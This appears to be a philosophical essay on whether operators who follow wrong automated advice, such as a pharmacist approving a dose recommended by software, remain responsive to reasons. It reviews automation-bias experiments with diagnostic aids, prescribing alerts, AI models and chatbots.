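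Suppose we describe the pharmacist's mechanism as deliberation about whether a dose is safe. The relevant scenarios then include every case in which she deliberates, with or without software. She caught overdoses for years before the hospital bought the program, so she counts as receptive.

If the mechanism is instead deliberation after reading the software's advice, her years of unaided work are irrelevant. The test must measure how often she would recognise contrary reasons with a recommendation already on the screen, and only experiments of the kind just described could measure this.

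Or perhaps her mechanism was accepting whatever the software advises, without considering anything else on the chart. In that case she can't be receptive, whatever the experiments show. If the patient's age makes her hesitate in some scenario, she is no longer just accepting the advice, so that scenario involves a different mechanism and doesn't count. This is true even if the slightest oddity on the chart would have made her read it properly.

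All three descriptions might be true of a single approval. The broad one seems too lenient, because it tests her mostly without the advice suspected of impairing her. The narrow one makes her fail by definition. Deliberation after reading advice is the most useful description for finding out how advice affects receptivity, because it holds the advice fixed and varies the contrary reasons. That gives experimenters a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that this is the mechanism on which her responsibility depends.

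Even a complete record of one operator's decisions can hide a mixture of processes, as a group average can. Perhaps Ines reads the chart properly on 60% of orders, catching nearly every error there, and approves almost all the rest at a glance. She would then reject about 60% of wrong doses, just as she would if she read every chart with moderate success. If she approved the child's dose at a glance, her accuracy when she reads charts is evidence about a process she wasn't using.

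The philosopher Carl Ginet proposed a test that does without mechanisms. As Fischer reports it, the test asks whether the agent, with all the dispositions she actually had at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. For the pharmacist, that means keeping her tiredness and her trust in the software and changing only the chart. Fischer finds the suggestion attractive but suspects that the problem will return, because one still has to say what belongs to the agent as she actually was. Her trust in the software presumably belongs to her, but if her failure to look at the patient's age that night does too, she could not have recognised the age as a reason.

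McKenna thinks the theory needs proper standards for sameness of mechanism, and has sketched some that draw on how morally competent people interpret actions as showing good or ill will towards others. On such a standard, two hurried approvals might be of the same kind if they showed the same indifference to patients, even if the pharmacist glanced at the chart in only one. That suits a theory about whom to blame, but it is less useful to an experimenter, who has to decide which conditions to vary before knowing what attitude, if any, an approval expresses.

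A more radical proposal is to judge the mechanism by whether it responds to reasons often enough in the actual world over a span of time, instead of by how it responds in possible scenarios. Part of the motivation is that a response in a merely possible scenario seems a poor basis for blaming someone who failed in the actual one. The proposal would bring the theory much closer to the experiments and to the logs that hospitals already keep. It would also restore a version of the argument from error rates, because a long run of failures by one person would constitute a lack of capacity instead of only being evidence of one.

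The proposal needs a standard for "sufficiently often", though, and a rule for how much history to examine. It also has to count responses to right recommendations, because otherwise Paul would score as well as Ines. A history contains only the reasons that happened to arise, so a pharmacist whose software has never been wrong has had no opportunity to show whether she would notice an error. Individuating mechanisms is still a problem, since someone has to decide which of last year's approvals came from the mechanism that produced this one.

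### The earlier dispute over situations

Philosophers have already had much of this argument about a different set of experiments. Situationism is the view that features of a situation influence behaviour in powerful and surprising ways, even when they have little bearing on what people should do. Warmke reviews the evidence in *Responsibility and Situationism* (2022). In one study from 1973, seminary students crossing a campus to give a talk on the Good Samaritan passed a man slumped in an alleyway. Of those in little hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told to hurry most. In another study, people heard a crash and cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with someone who did nothing.

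Both situations have counterparts at work. Operators are often in a hurry, and a monitoring system that gives no alert is a little like the companion who stays seated.

Dana Nelkin, whom Warmke quotes, argued in 2005 that such subjects do not seem to be acting for good reasons and seem "stuck" in that pattern, which raises the question of whether they can act for good reasons. Her argument is close to the argument from error rates. Several philosophers, including Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns, have answered it by distinguishing a capacity from its exercise. They argue that responsibility requires the capacity to respond to reasons, and that the experiments show only that situations affect how people use it. David Brink calls a lack of the capacity a competence error and a failure to use it a performance error. As evidence that the capacity survives, Warmke asks whether the seminary students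 would have walked past a man who was on fire or had an axe in his skull.

McKenna and Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, call their version of this reply pessimistic realism. On this view, people are generally free and responsible, but situations may interfere with how they use their capacity to respond to reasons, or may narrow the range of reasons they can respond to, though not enough to take them below the threshold for responsibility.

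The distinction between having a capacity and using it also applies to operators, and it is enough to block the quick argument. The evidence that the capacity survives transfers less well. A burning man is a stronger reason to stop than a slumped one, but he is also much harder to overlook. Even though the students would have noticed a burning man, they might have been unable, in their hurry, to notice the slumped man who was actually there. Similarly, a pharmacist who would notice a thousandfold overdose might be unable to notice a twofold one while a recommendation is on the screen. If Todd and Tognazzini are right that an agent must be able to recognise the sufficient reason actually present, glaring cases are the wrong ones to test. Operators are easier to study than the seminary students in one respect, because a simulator can safely present overdoses of any size.

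Warmke also argues that a person who never becomes aware of a fact need not be unresponsive to reasons. Failing to dig out a gold bar hidden behind one's bathroom wall does not call one's capacities into question. This argument would excuse the pharmacist if the software had kept the patient's age on a page she could not open. It fits her actual case less well, because the age was in plain view and the recommendation may have kept her from noticing it. Warmke allows that if responsiveness includes some capacity to perceive one's surroundings, a situation that degrades perception may impair responsiveness.

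He admits that the reply he defends has weaknesses. Competence errors are hard to tell from performance errors, and if performance errors became frequent enough, it would be hard to believe that the capacity was intact. He imagines that someone slips him a drug that makes him much less attentive to others for half an hour. He still has his usual capacities in the ordinary sense, yet the drug seems to excuse him. A recommender that dulled a pharmacist's attention for a whole shift would raise the same doubt. Her excuse is weaker than his because she knows that the software is there, but she may have no idea how it affects her attention.

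In *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, Sartorio raises the objection that matters most for experiments, which is aimed at defences that rely on patterns of possible scenarios. As Warmke explains it, someone who wants to know whether hurried people are responsive to reasons learns nothing from scenarios in which they are not hurried. Some circumstances must therefore stay fixed, but if all of them do, nothing is left to vary. Sartorio asks for a principled way to decide which to fix, and she thinks theories of this kind rest on shaky foundations without one. This is the individuation problem again, applied to circumstances instead of mechanisms.

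Manuel Vargas responds by making responsiveness relative to circumstances, so that we judge a hurried person by how they respond in other hurried situations. According to Warmke, Herdova and Kearns point out that situations will then undermine people's agency more often than on Fischer and Ravizza's version. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, Vargas (2013) accepts that situationism is a genuine threat, but thinks reasons-responsiveness theories can largely meet it if they give up several familiar assumptions about responsible agency.

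For operators, Vargas's approach would keep the software, its record of reliability, the workload and the screen layout the same, and change the medical facts. The workload has to stay the same because, to judge by Parasuraman and colleagues' results, operators would seem more receptive than they are in a test that gave them no other work. The layout has to stay the same because almost any pharmacist would notice an age that flashed red. These choices are easier to make than the corresponding ones for the seminary students, since an experimenter can switch a recommender on and off and log everything it displays. Operators would also do worse on this test than on one that counted their unaided work.

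On Sartorio's own view, as Warmke describes it, the question is whether the agent was appropriately sensitive to the reasons there were in the actual sequence of events, without regard to possible scenarios. The pharmacist's handling of other orders would then be relevant only as evidence of what happened during this one. An experimenter who took that view would focus less on counting wrong decisions and more on tracing what happened to the contrary reason in each one.

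## Three ways a contrary reason is lost

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) traced commission errors in this way in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They had a normally reliable recommender give people a wrong diagnosis, and recorded what each person looked at before accepting or rejecting it. They distinguish three ways operators make this error. The operator may not check all the information that would expose the mistake, may look at all of it without taking it in, or may take it in and follow the recommender anyway.

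The pharmacist could have failed to act on the child's age in any of these ways. She might never have looked at that corner of the screen. She might have seen the age without taking it in. Or she might have noticed it and assumed that the software had already allowed for it. Her ability to respond to reasons failed differently in each case.

### A task that records every look

The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range by itself. Now and then something breaks in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a valve that leaks or a sensor that gives false readings. Each fault then goes as follows:

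1. An alarm lights up and a clock starts.
2. The recommender, a program called AFIRA, displays a diagnosis.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values.
4. The operator sends a repair order. In the most automated version, the operator only confirms the diagnosis and AFIRA does the rest.
5. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep the system stable by hand until a correct repair is complete.

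Throughout, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

The display hides the readings in step 3. To see one, the operator clicks on the tank, flow meter or graph, and the value appears for ten seconds. Each look is therefore logged as a click, whereas with a display that showed everything at once, experimenters would need an eye tracker to know where a person had looked. Manzey and colleagues had also worked out which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis, so they could tell whether a person had checked a diagnosis completely. Most faults took two to four readings, and the hardest took two readings plus two interventions in the system to see how it reacted. But a click shows only that the person opened a reading, not that they absorbed it.

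The students had practised finding faults without AFIRA and passed a test of that skill. The experimenters told them that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The contrary evidence was accessible by the standard Jovchevski and colleagues propose, since a trained person could get it with a few clicks and would know what it meant.

### How many errors followed a full check

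Of the 56 participants in the first experiment, 14 worked without AFIRA and 42 used one of three versions of it. The versions gave the same diagnoses but differed in how much else they did. AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 AFIRA users, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between versions. Thirteen of the 14 people without AFIRA diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

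Seven of the 18 who made the error had left their check incomplete. The other 11 (61%) had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 new participants, partly to explain the behaviour of people like those 11. At the end of the session AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, and the program stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The experimenters then asked what AFIRA had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the important ones related to each other. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, the first report of this experiment, classifies the answers. People who had opened everything but could not report what they had seen were judged to have checked without awareness. People who could report the contradiction but had followed AFIRA anyway were judged to have discounted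 it.

Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked fully. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and one could.

Half of the participants saw AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 made the error at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen AFIRA fail. The difference is statistically significant but is based on 11 errors in total. Whether AFIRA had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no detectable difference.

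Errors after a full check were less common in an earlier study with a version of the same task. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed 23 people, of whom 74% followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of these errors came after an incomplete check and 20% after a complete one. Another 2008 study, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, found an error rate of only 21%. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of the people who made the error in these two studies had not verified the diagnosis properly.

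The share of errors made after a full check depends heavily on how much people check, because when nearly everyone checks fully, most remaining errors will come from people who did. Bahner and colleagues' participants opened on average 60% of the relevant readings, whereas those in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment completed about 93% of the strictly necessary steps.

It is more useful to know how often people who check fully still go wrong, and the published counts give a minimum. In the first experiment, at most 35 people can have fully checked the wrong diagnosis, the 11 who followed it and the 24 who did not, so at least 31% of full checkers made the error. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at least 6%. A full check seems to have protected people much better in the second experiment, where half had already seen AFIRA fail.

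### The same errors in prescribing

Medical students have made similar errors in a task much closer to the pharmacist's. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe lists of medicines for fictional patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. When the alert system was wrong, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double check with a built-in drug reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed.

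In the simplest cases, 69% of students withheld the safe medicine after a false alarm, compared with 3% when the alert system was off. (The paper reports "65.8%" more errors, meaning percentage points; the error was about 20 times as common.) When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, 79% of students prescribed it, compared with 46% when the system was off. When the system correctly flagged it, 7.5% prescribed it, so the students had good reason to value the system.

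*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined the log of who had opened the drug reference. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the system failed to flag it than when they had no system. Students who did not look up the relevant medicine made more errors of both kinds. But 45.9% of the students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alarm still obeyed the alarm.

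### Not checking fully

An operator who never opens the decisive reading cannot recognise the contrary reason it contains. Her lack of that information does not show that her receptivity to reasons was intact, because she could have opened the reading with one click.

One could argue that this is a failure of receptivity after all. AFIRA can be wrong, and the experimenters had warned everyone to check. Both are reasons to look, and an operator who doesn't look has failed to recognise them, though they are different from the reason the reading would have given her.

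Some of the evidence supports this argument. Everyone in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment heard the same warning. In the two groups that worked for two hours, people who had also met a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97% of the necessary readings, while those who had only heard the warning opened 92%. The people who had met the wrong diagnosis kept up their checking even while their trust in AFIRA slowly recovered. The others had a good reason to check every time, but apparently did not give it full weight until they saw AFIRA fail.

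Bahner and colleagues found that this kind of learning can be narrow. During training, half of their participants met two faults that AFIRA failed to announce. Afterwards they looked at more readings while no alarm was sounding (about 19 a minute, compared with 14 for the others), and only 18% of them overlooked the next unannounced fault, compared with 80% of the others. Yet they checked AFIRA's diagnoses no more thoroughly and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators can distinguish between more and less reliable functions of the same device. That would be sensible, since a missed alarm is mainly evidence about alarms. But these participants had also been told that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis had been opening only about half of the relevant readings all along. They may have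 responded to one kind of reason for checking but hardly at all to another.

But the argument does not cover every failure to look. Many people who checked incompletely had opened most of the readings, so they evidently saw that they should check. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, people with the most automated version usually opened the readings for the hardest faults but tended to skip the interventions, which took longer. Either they thought they had done enough, or they knew they should go on and didn't. The second would be a failure of reactivity.

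Low nitrogen flow was a reason to reject the diagnosis, but the possibility of low flow was only a reason to look. That possibility exists for every diagnosis, right or wrong, and the operator can't tell whether a diagnosis is right before she looks. Her failure to look therefore doesn't show that she is insensitive to the facts that made this diagnosis wrong.

Not every lapse of attention can be a failure to recognise a reason for attending. The operator would have to attend to that reason to recognise it, and she would need a further reason to do that, and so on. At some point her attention follows habit or whatever stands out on the screen.

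Whether failing to look counts against an operator's receptivity depends on where her mechanism begins. If it begins once the readings are in front of her, an unopened reading is only a missing input and doesn't count against her receptivity. If it runs from the alarm to the repair order, it includes her decisions about what to open, so failing to recognize reasons to check makes it less receptive. The longer description seems better for an operator whose job is to verify. On the shorter one, she could approve every diagnosis without opening anything and still count as fully receptive, because she would never have had a reading to misjudge. This doesn't settle whether she is to blame for not looking.

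### Looking without taking in

Four people opened every reading but could not report what they had seen, which is harder to explain. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The flow would have been at its standard level if AFIRA's diagnosis had been right.

Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite two similar earlier findings. In a 1997 study by Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman, people monitored an automated system whose display was superimposed on that of another task, and they missed its failures even though these lay in their central vision. A 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator and found that pilots could look straight at the indicator for the automation's current mode and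 still get the mode wrong.

The first experiment had already hinted at this effect. While AFIRA's diagnoses were correct, people who later caught its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who missed the mistake kept their usual pace, while those who caught it slowed down, as one would expect of someone who has just seen a number that does not fit.

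None of this evidence is conclusive. The timing figures include people who had not checked fully, and a person who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down either. On the recall questions, only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked, so ordinary forgetfulness is unlikely to explain four out of five. But a contradiction that makes someone reject a diagnosis is also easy to remember. The three who reported a standard flow might have seen the real value briefly and then remembered one that suited their decision, much as many airline pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. The questions came immediately after the decision, so their memories had little time to change, but they could have.

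Unlike both of these, the prescribing experiment shows how often people look at contrary information without noticing it when they have no recommender. Among students who opened the reference for the dangerous medicine, 46% still prescribed it when the alert system failed to flag it, compared with 35% when there was no alert system. So most of this failure may have had nothing to do with automation. The 11-point difference is only a rough estimate of the system's effect, since different students may have chosen to look the medicine up in the two conditions.

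Some of the medical students may also have read the reference carefully without understanding that it ruled the medicine out. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Manzey and colleagues could largely exclude this explanation, because their participants had trained for hours and passed a test. But Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera do report one sign of inattention. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine scored lower on a measure of mental effort (cognitive load) than students who caught it. The study found no such difference for students who obeyed a false alarm.

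If the four people really did not take in what they opened, their failure was one of receptivity, though in an unusual form. They had access to the contrary reading, which was on the screen at their own request, and reactivity was not the problem because they had not recognised the reason. They knew what a low nitrogen flow would mean but believed that the flow was normal. A defender of their receptivity could treat this factual mistake as simple ignorance, which belongs under Fischer's separate knowledge condition.

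But these operators already had all the information, so supplying more could not have cured their ignorance. It arose in how they reached their decision. A mechanism that does not register a low reading when it appears has failed to recognise a reason that was there, even if it can weigh the same reading correctly in a quiz. It is therefore better to count this as a failure of receptivity, at least on that occasion. Each person in the first experiment faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment does not show that anyone lacked the capacity to do better.

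### Taking in and discounting

Only one of the 11 people who erred in the second experiment could report all the contradictory readings, and he could not give a clear reason for following AFIRA anyway.

The remaining data may include others like him. Bahner and colleagues did not ask people what they had seen, and neither did Manzey and colleagues in their first experiment, so some of those who erred after a full check may have discounted the evidence instead of overlooking it. The same is true of the medical students who opened the reference and obeyed the false alarm.

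An operator who sees contrary evidence and discounts it can be failing in several different ways. Suppose two operators both notice the low nitrogen flow. One concludes that AFIRA is wrong but confirms its diagnosis to save trouble, which is a failure of reactivity. The other gives the low flow almost no weight against AFIRA's diagnosis. Her receptivity has failed, even though her eyesight and memory are perfect, because receptivity requires recognising a sufficient reason as sufficient.

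The last operator suspects that the flow meter is broken. Her suspicion is plausible, because sensors in this system can be defective and AFIRA has been right every time so far. If her evidence favoured AFIRA over the meter, she made a reasonable judgment that happened to be wrong. The design of these experiments makes that defence unlikely here. Manzey and colleagues state that the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the man who discounted them did not mention a faulty sensor. The defence is even weaker for the medical students, because the researchers had told them to rely on the reference whenever it disagreed with an alert.

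Six of the 11 people never assembled the evidence, and four more apparently never noticed what it said. This suggests that the usual picture of automation bias, in which a person sees that the machine is wrong and defers to it, fits only a small part of the errors in this task, although one case is too few to show how common discounting is.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak type, the operator follows the system's recommendation without consulting accessible contrary evidence, while in the strong type she follows it despite having attended to that evidence. They associate the weak type with negligence and the strong type with deference, in which she gives the recommender's judgment more authority than her own because of its source.

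One of their examples of strong bias is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but he accepts the rating because the system has usually been accurate. If the rating proves wrong, they count his decision as biased despite his low confidence in his own judgment, because he had a specific reason not to trust the system in this case.

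The distinction handles two of the three routes well. An operator who doesn't open the readings shows weak bias, and one who opens them, understands them and overrules them shows strong bias. But it doesn't clearly cover the four who looked at the evidence without taking it in. They consulted the evidence, so they don't meet the definition of weak bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe as a failure to attempt verification. Whether they meet the definition of strong bias depends on its wording. In one place the operator must be "aware of" the contrary evidence, and these four were not. Elsewhere she need only have attended to it. The four did look at it, but they seem not to have managed even the "simple registration of the evidence" that Jovchevski and colleagues say is enough to count as attending.

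They are aware that the category is untidy. They report Parasuraman and Manzey's observation that when people follow bad advice after sampling the evidence, it is unclear whether they weighed the evidence badly or neglected it, and they find both explanations plausible. But if people neglected the evidence, they were not deferring in this sense, which requires a person to treat the recommender's judgment as better than her own. The three people who believed the nitrogen flow was normal thought their own check agreed with AFIRA, so they had no contrary judgment to give up.

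The simplest repair would be to widen weak bias to cover inadequate checks as well as missing ones. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera's results support this. Students who obeyed false alarms spent a smaller share of their time in the drug reference than students who made no error (24% versus 30%), and the researchers suggest treating verification as a matter of degree. But the widened category would fit less well with negligence. Someone who opens every reading but absorbs none of them may sincerely believe that she has followed her instructions, unlike someone who skips a reading and can know that she has skipped it.

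Jovchevski and colleagues' example of weak bias shows how much the missing category matters. They use the 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, and cite reduced sampling of information as one reason for its commission errors. Lyell and colleagues took that point in their paper from earlier studies, including Bahner's. When they later analysed their own logs, they found that many students had not looked at the relevant reference, but that nearly half of those who opened it obeyed the false alarm. Some of these students may have skimmed the page, some may have misunderstood it, and others may have understood it and trusted the alert more. To sort them into weak and strong cases, the researchers would have had to stop each student at the moment of decision and ask what they had understood from the page.

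## How operators respond to wrong advice from AI systems

Most experiments with newer AI systems record whether people accepted wrong advice but, unlike the space-capsule experiments, seldom record what those people had looked at or noticed. The acceptance rates also vary widely. In one experiment, pathologists replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 7% of their decisions. In another, people solving puzzles accepted 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. Part of that gap comes from differences between the people and the tasks, but a good deal of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

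### Pathologists and cadets

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the test can miss a mutation if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026; first analysis of the same data published in 2025), 28 specialists, most with over 15 years' experience, made such estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the images again, this time with predictions from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half of them. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one DNA sequencing method.

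The specialists made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of them (7%), a specialist who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate that matched its prediction. In another 29, a specialist who had been wrong without the AI adopted its correct prediction.

That 7% is out of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the specialist was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the specialist was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Specialists often disagree about such images, and a specialist may well judge the same image differently two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure how often that happens.

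Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each assisted estimate as a weighted mix of the specialist's earlier estimate (0.55) and the AI's prediction (0.44). They call the prediction's influence anchoring, which means giving disproportionate weight to information encountered early. But as they acknowledge, moving about halfway towards an independent second opinion is often sensible. The weights may also exaggerate the AI's influence. A specialist's earlier estimate is an imperfect record of what she sees in an image, and a reasonably accurate prediction contains information about the same cells. The prediction would therefore help to forecast her second estimate even if she had never seen the prediction.

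Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Reversals were equally common with and without it (19 out of 280 each), but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but not more frequent. However, with 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (a simple t-test gives p of about 0.2).

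The experiment recorded the specialists' estimates and confidence, but not what they noticed. The screen marked the cells that the AI had detected, so a specialist could in principle see that the AI had counted the wrong ones. A specialist who kept her own estimate may have spotted such a mistake, or may just have trusted herself more than the AI.

Low rates also appear in *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), which compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were about the same age and had also attended university. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, the visible features and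 a guide were enough to determine the correct answer.

Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of those easier trials with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. Even these rates probably understate the bias because, judging by the number of trials, they include people who had already chosen the wrong answer that the AI then recommended, and so could not switch to it.

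The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure appears to include everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, even if that answer was also right, so it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

Some members of the public may have had no good reason of their own to reject the wrong advice. The public got 52% of the practice questions right, on a task where guessing gives 50%, while cadets got 77%. If people can't tell the aircraft apart, following the advice is not obviously a bias. Skill doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though. After controlling for group, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, although five practice questions are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in military training, knowledge of AI and the year of the survey (2022 for the public, 2025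 for the cadets), so the comparison can't show why the cadets followed wrong advice less often.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets therefore took account of a reason for trusting the source, but they may not have looked at the wings again.

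### Puzzles with a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with seven puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

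In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone solved only 46% of the puzzles, and people with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, about 14 percentage points fewer. They consulted it on 53% of those puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which means that only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted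 replaced a right one.

In these puzzles, the reason to reject a wrong answer is a piece of arithmetic that people have to do for themselves. Shaw and Nave did not record whether anyone did it. People with access to the chatbot were more confident on average than people without it (77% and 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. In a later study that asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. If many of them had seen the mistake and deferred anyway, they should have been less confident when it was wrong, so most of them probably didn't recognise the error. But they may have read the explanation carefully and missed the flaw, which would not be surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense.

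A person who lacks sufficient reason for any answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports on people who answered six questions and could decline any of them. Those who could consult an AI system declined less often, even when its advice was wrong and they stood to gain by being accurate. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject advice would miss this effect. For example, an operator who would have said "I can't tell from this chart" when working alone may approve a dose because the software recommended one.

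Some people follow advice they disagree with. In an experiment published in 2024 by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues, people played a game for real money in which they could cooperate with a partner. Cooperation rose from 6% to 44% with AI advice. The researchers report that people followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This is closer to strong automation bias than anything in the puzzle studies, because these people had formed a contrary judgment and then set it aside. However, cooperating is also friendly, so some players may have welcomed a reason to do it without thinking that the AI knew better.

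### Doctors with faulty diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions. The doctors could probably have found reasons to reject the wrong suggestions in the ordinary medical resources.

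Doctors who received only error-free AI suggestions ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received some faulty suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. Half of the second group's suggestions were correct, so the gap in cases with a faulty suggestion was presumably about twice as large.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no third group without ChatGPT to show how much of the gap came from deferring to wrong suggestions. A doctor who recognized every faulty suggestion would still have had to diagnose those patients unaided, while doctors in the other group had the correct answer in front of them. Some of the gap would therefore have appeared even if nobody had deferred to a wrong suggestion.

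The graders scored the diagnoses, the proposed next steps, and how well each doctor set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis. The last of these is close to a measure of recognition, because a doctor who lists a finding that counts against the suggested diagnosis has recognised it, whatever she decides. The overall score combines all three elements and was 14 points lower in the group with faulty suggestions. A separate score for opposing evidence, on the patients with faulty suggestions, would give much more information about receptivity.

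An earlier experiment on mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in 2023 to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

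| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures again compare wrong advice with right advice, so they combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Still, it seems unlikely that inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated only a fifth of those mammograms correctly. The experiment recorded the radiologists' ratings but not what they saw in the images.

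### Caseworkers and civil servants

Some of the best evidence that operators can remain receptive to reasons comes from people doing their ordinary work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and a statistical model gives them a risk score for each case. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores they saw. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

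The call workers seem to have used other information, such as what the caller had told them, and to have departed from the score more often when that information conflicted with it. General distrust of the software can't explain why they rejected wrong scores more often than right ones, because it would have led them to reject both alike. They weren't ignoring the software either, since their decisions had changed when the county introduced it. In the terms used earlier to compare Ines and Paul, the two imaginary pharmacists, the call workers could to some extent tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

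The records do not show whether any call worker thought a score was wrong. She may just have weighed an alarming phone call against a low score. That would still make her receptive to reasons, because an alarming call is itself a reason to decide differently. A more serious limit is that the result is an average, so some call workers may have followed nearly all the wrong scores.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found little sign of special deference to machines in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with warning signals from other sources. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third experiment were civil servants.

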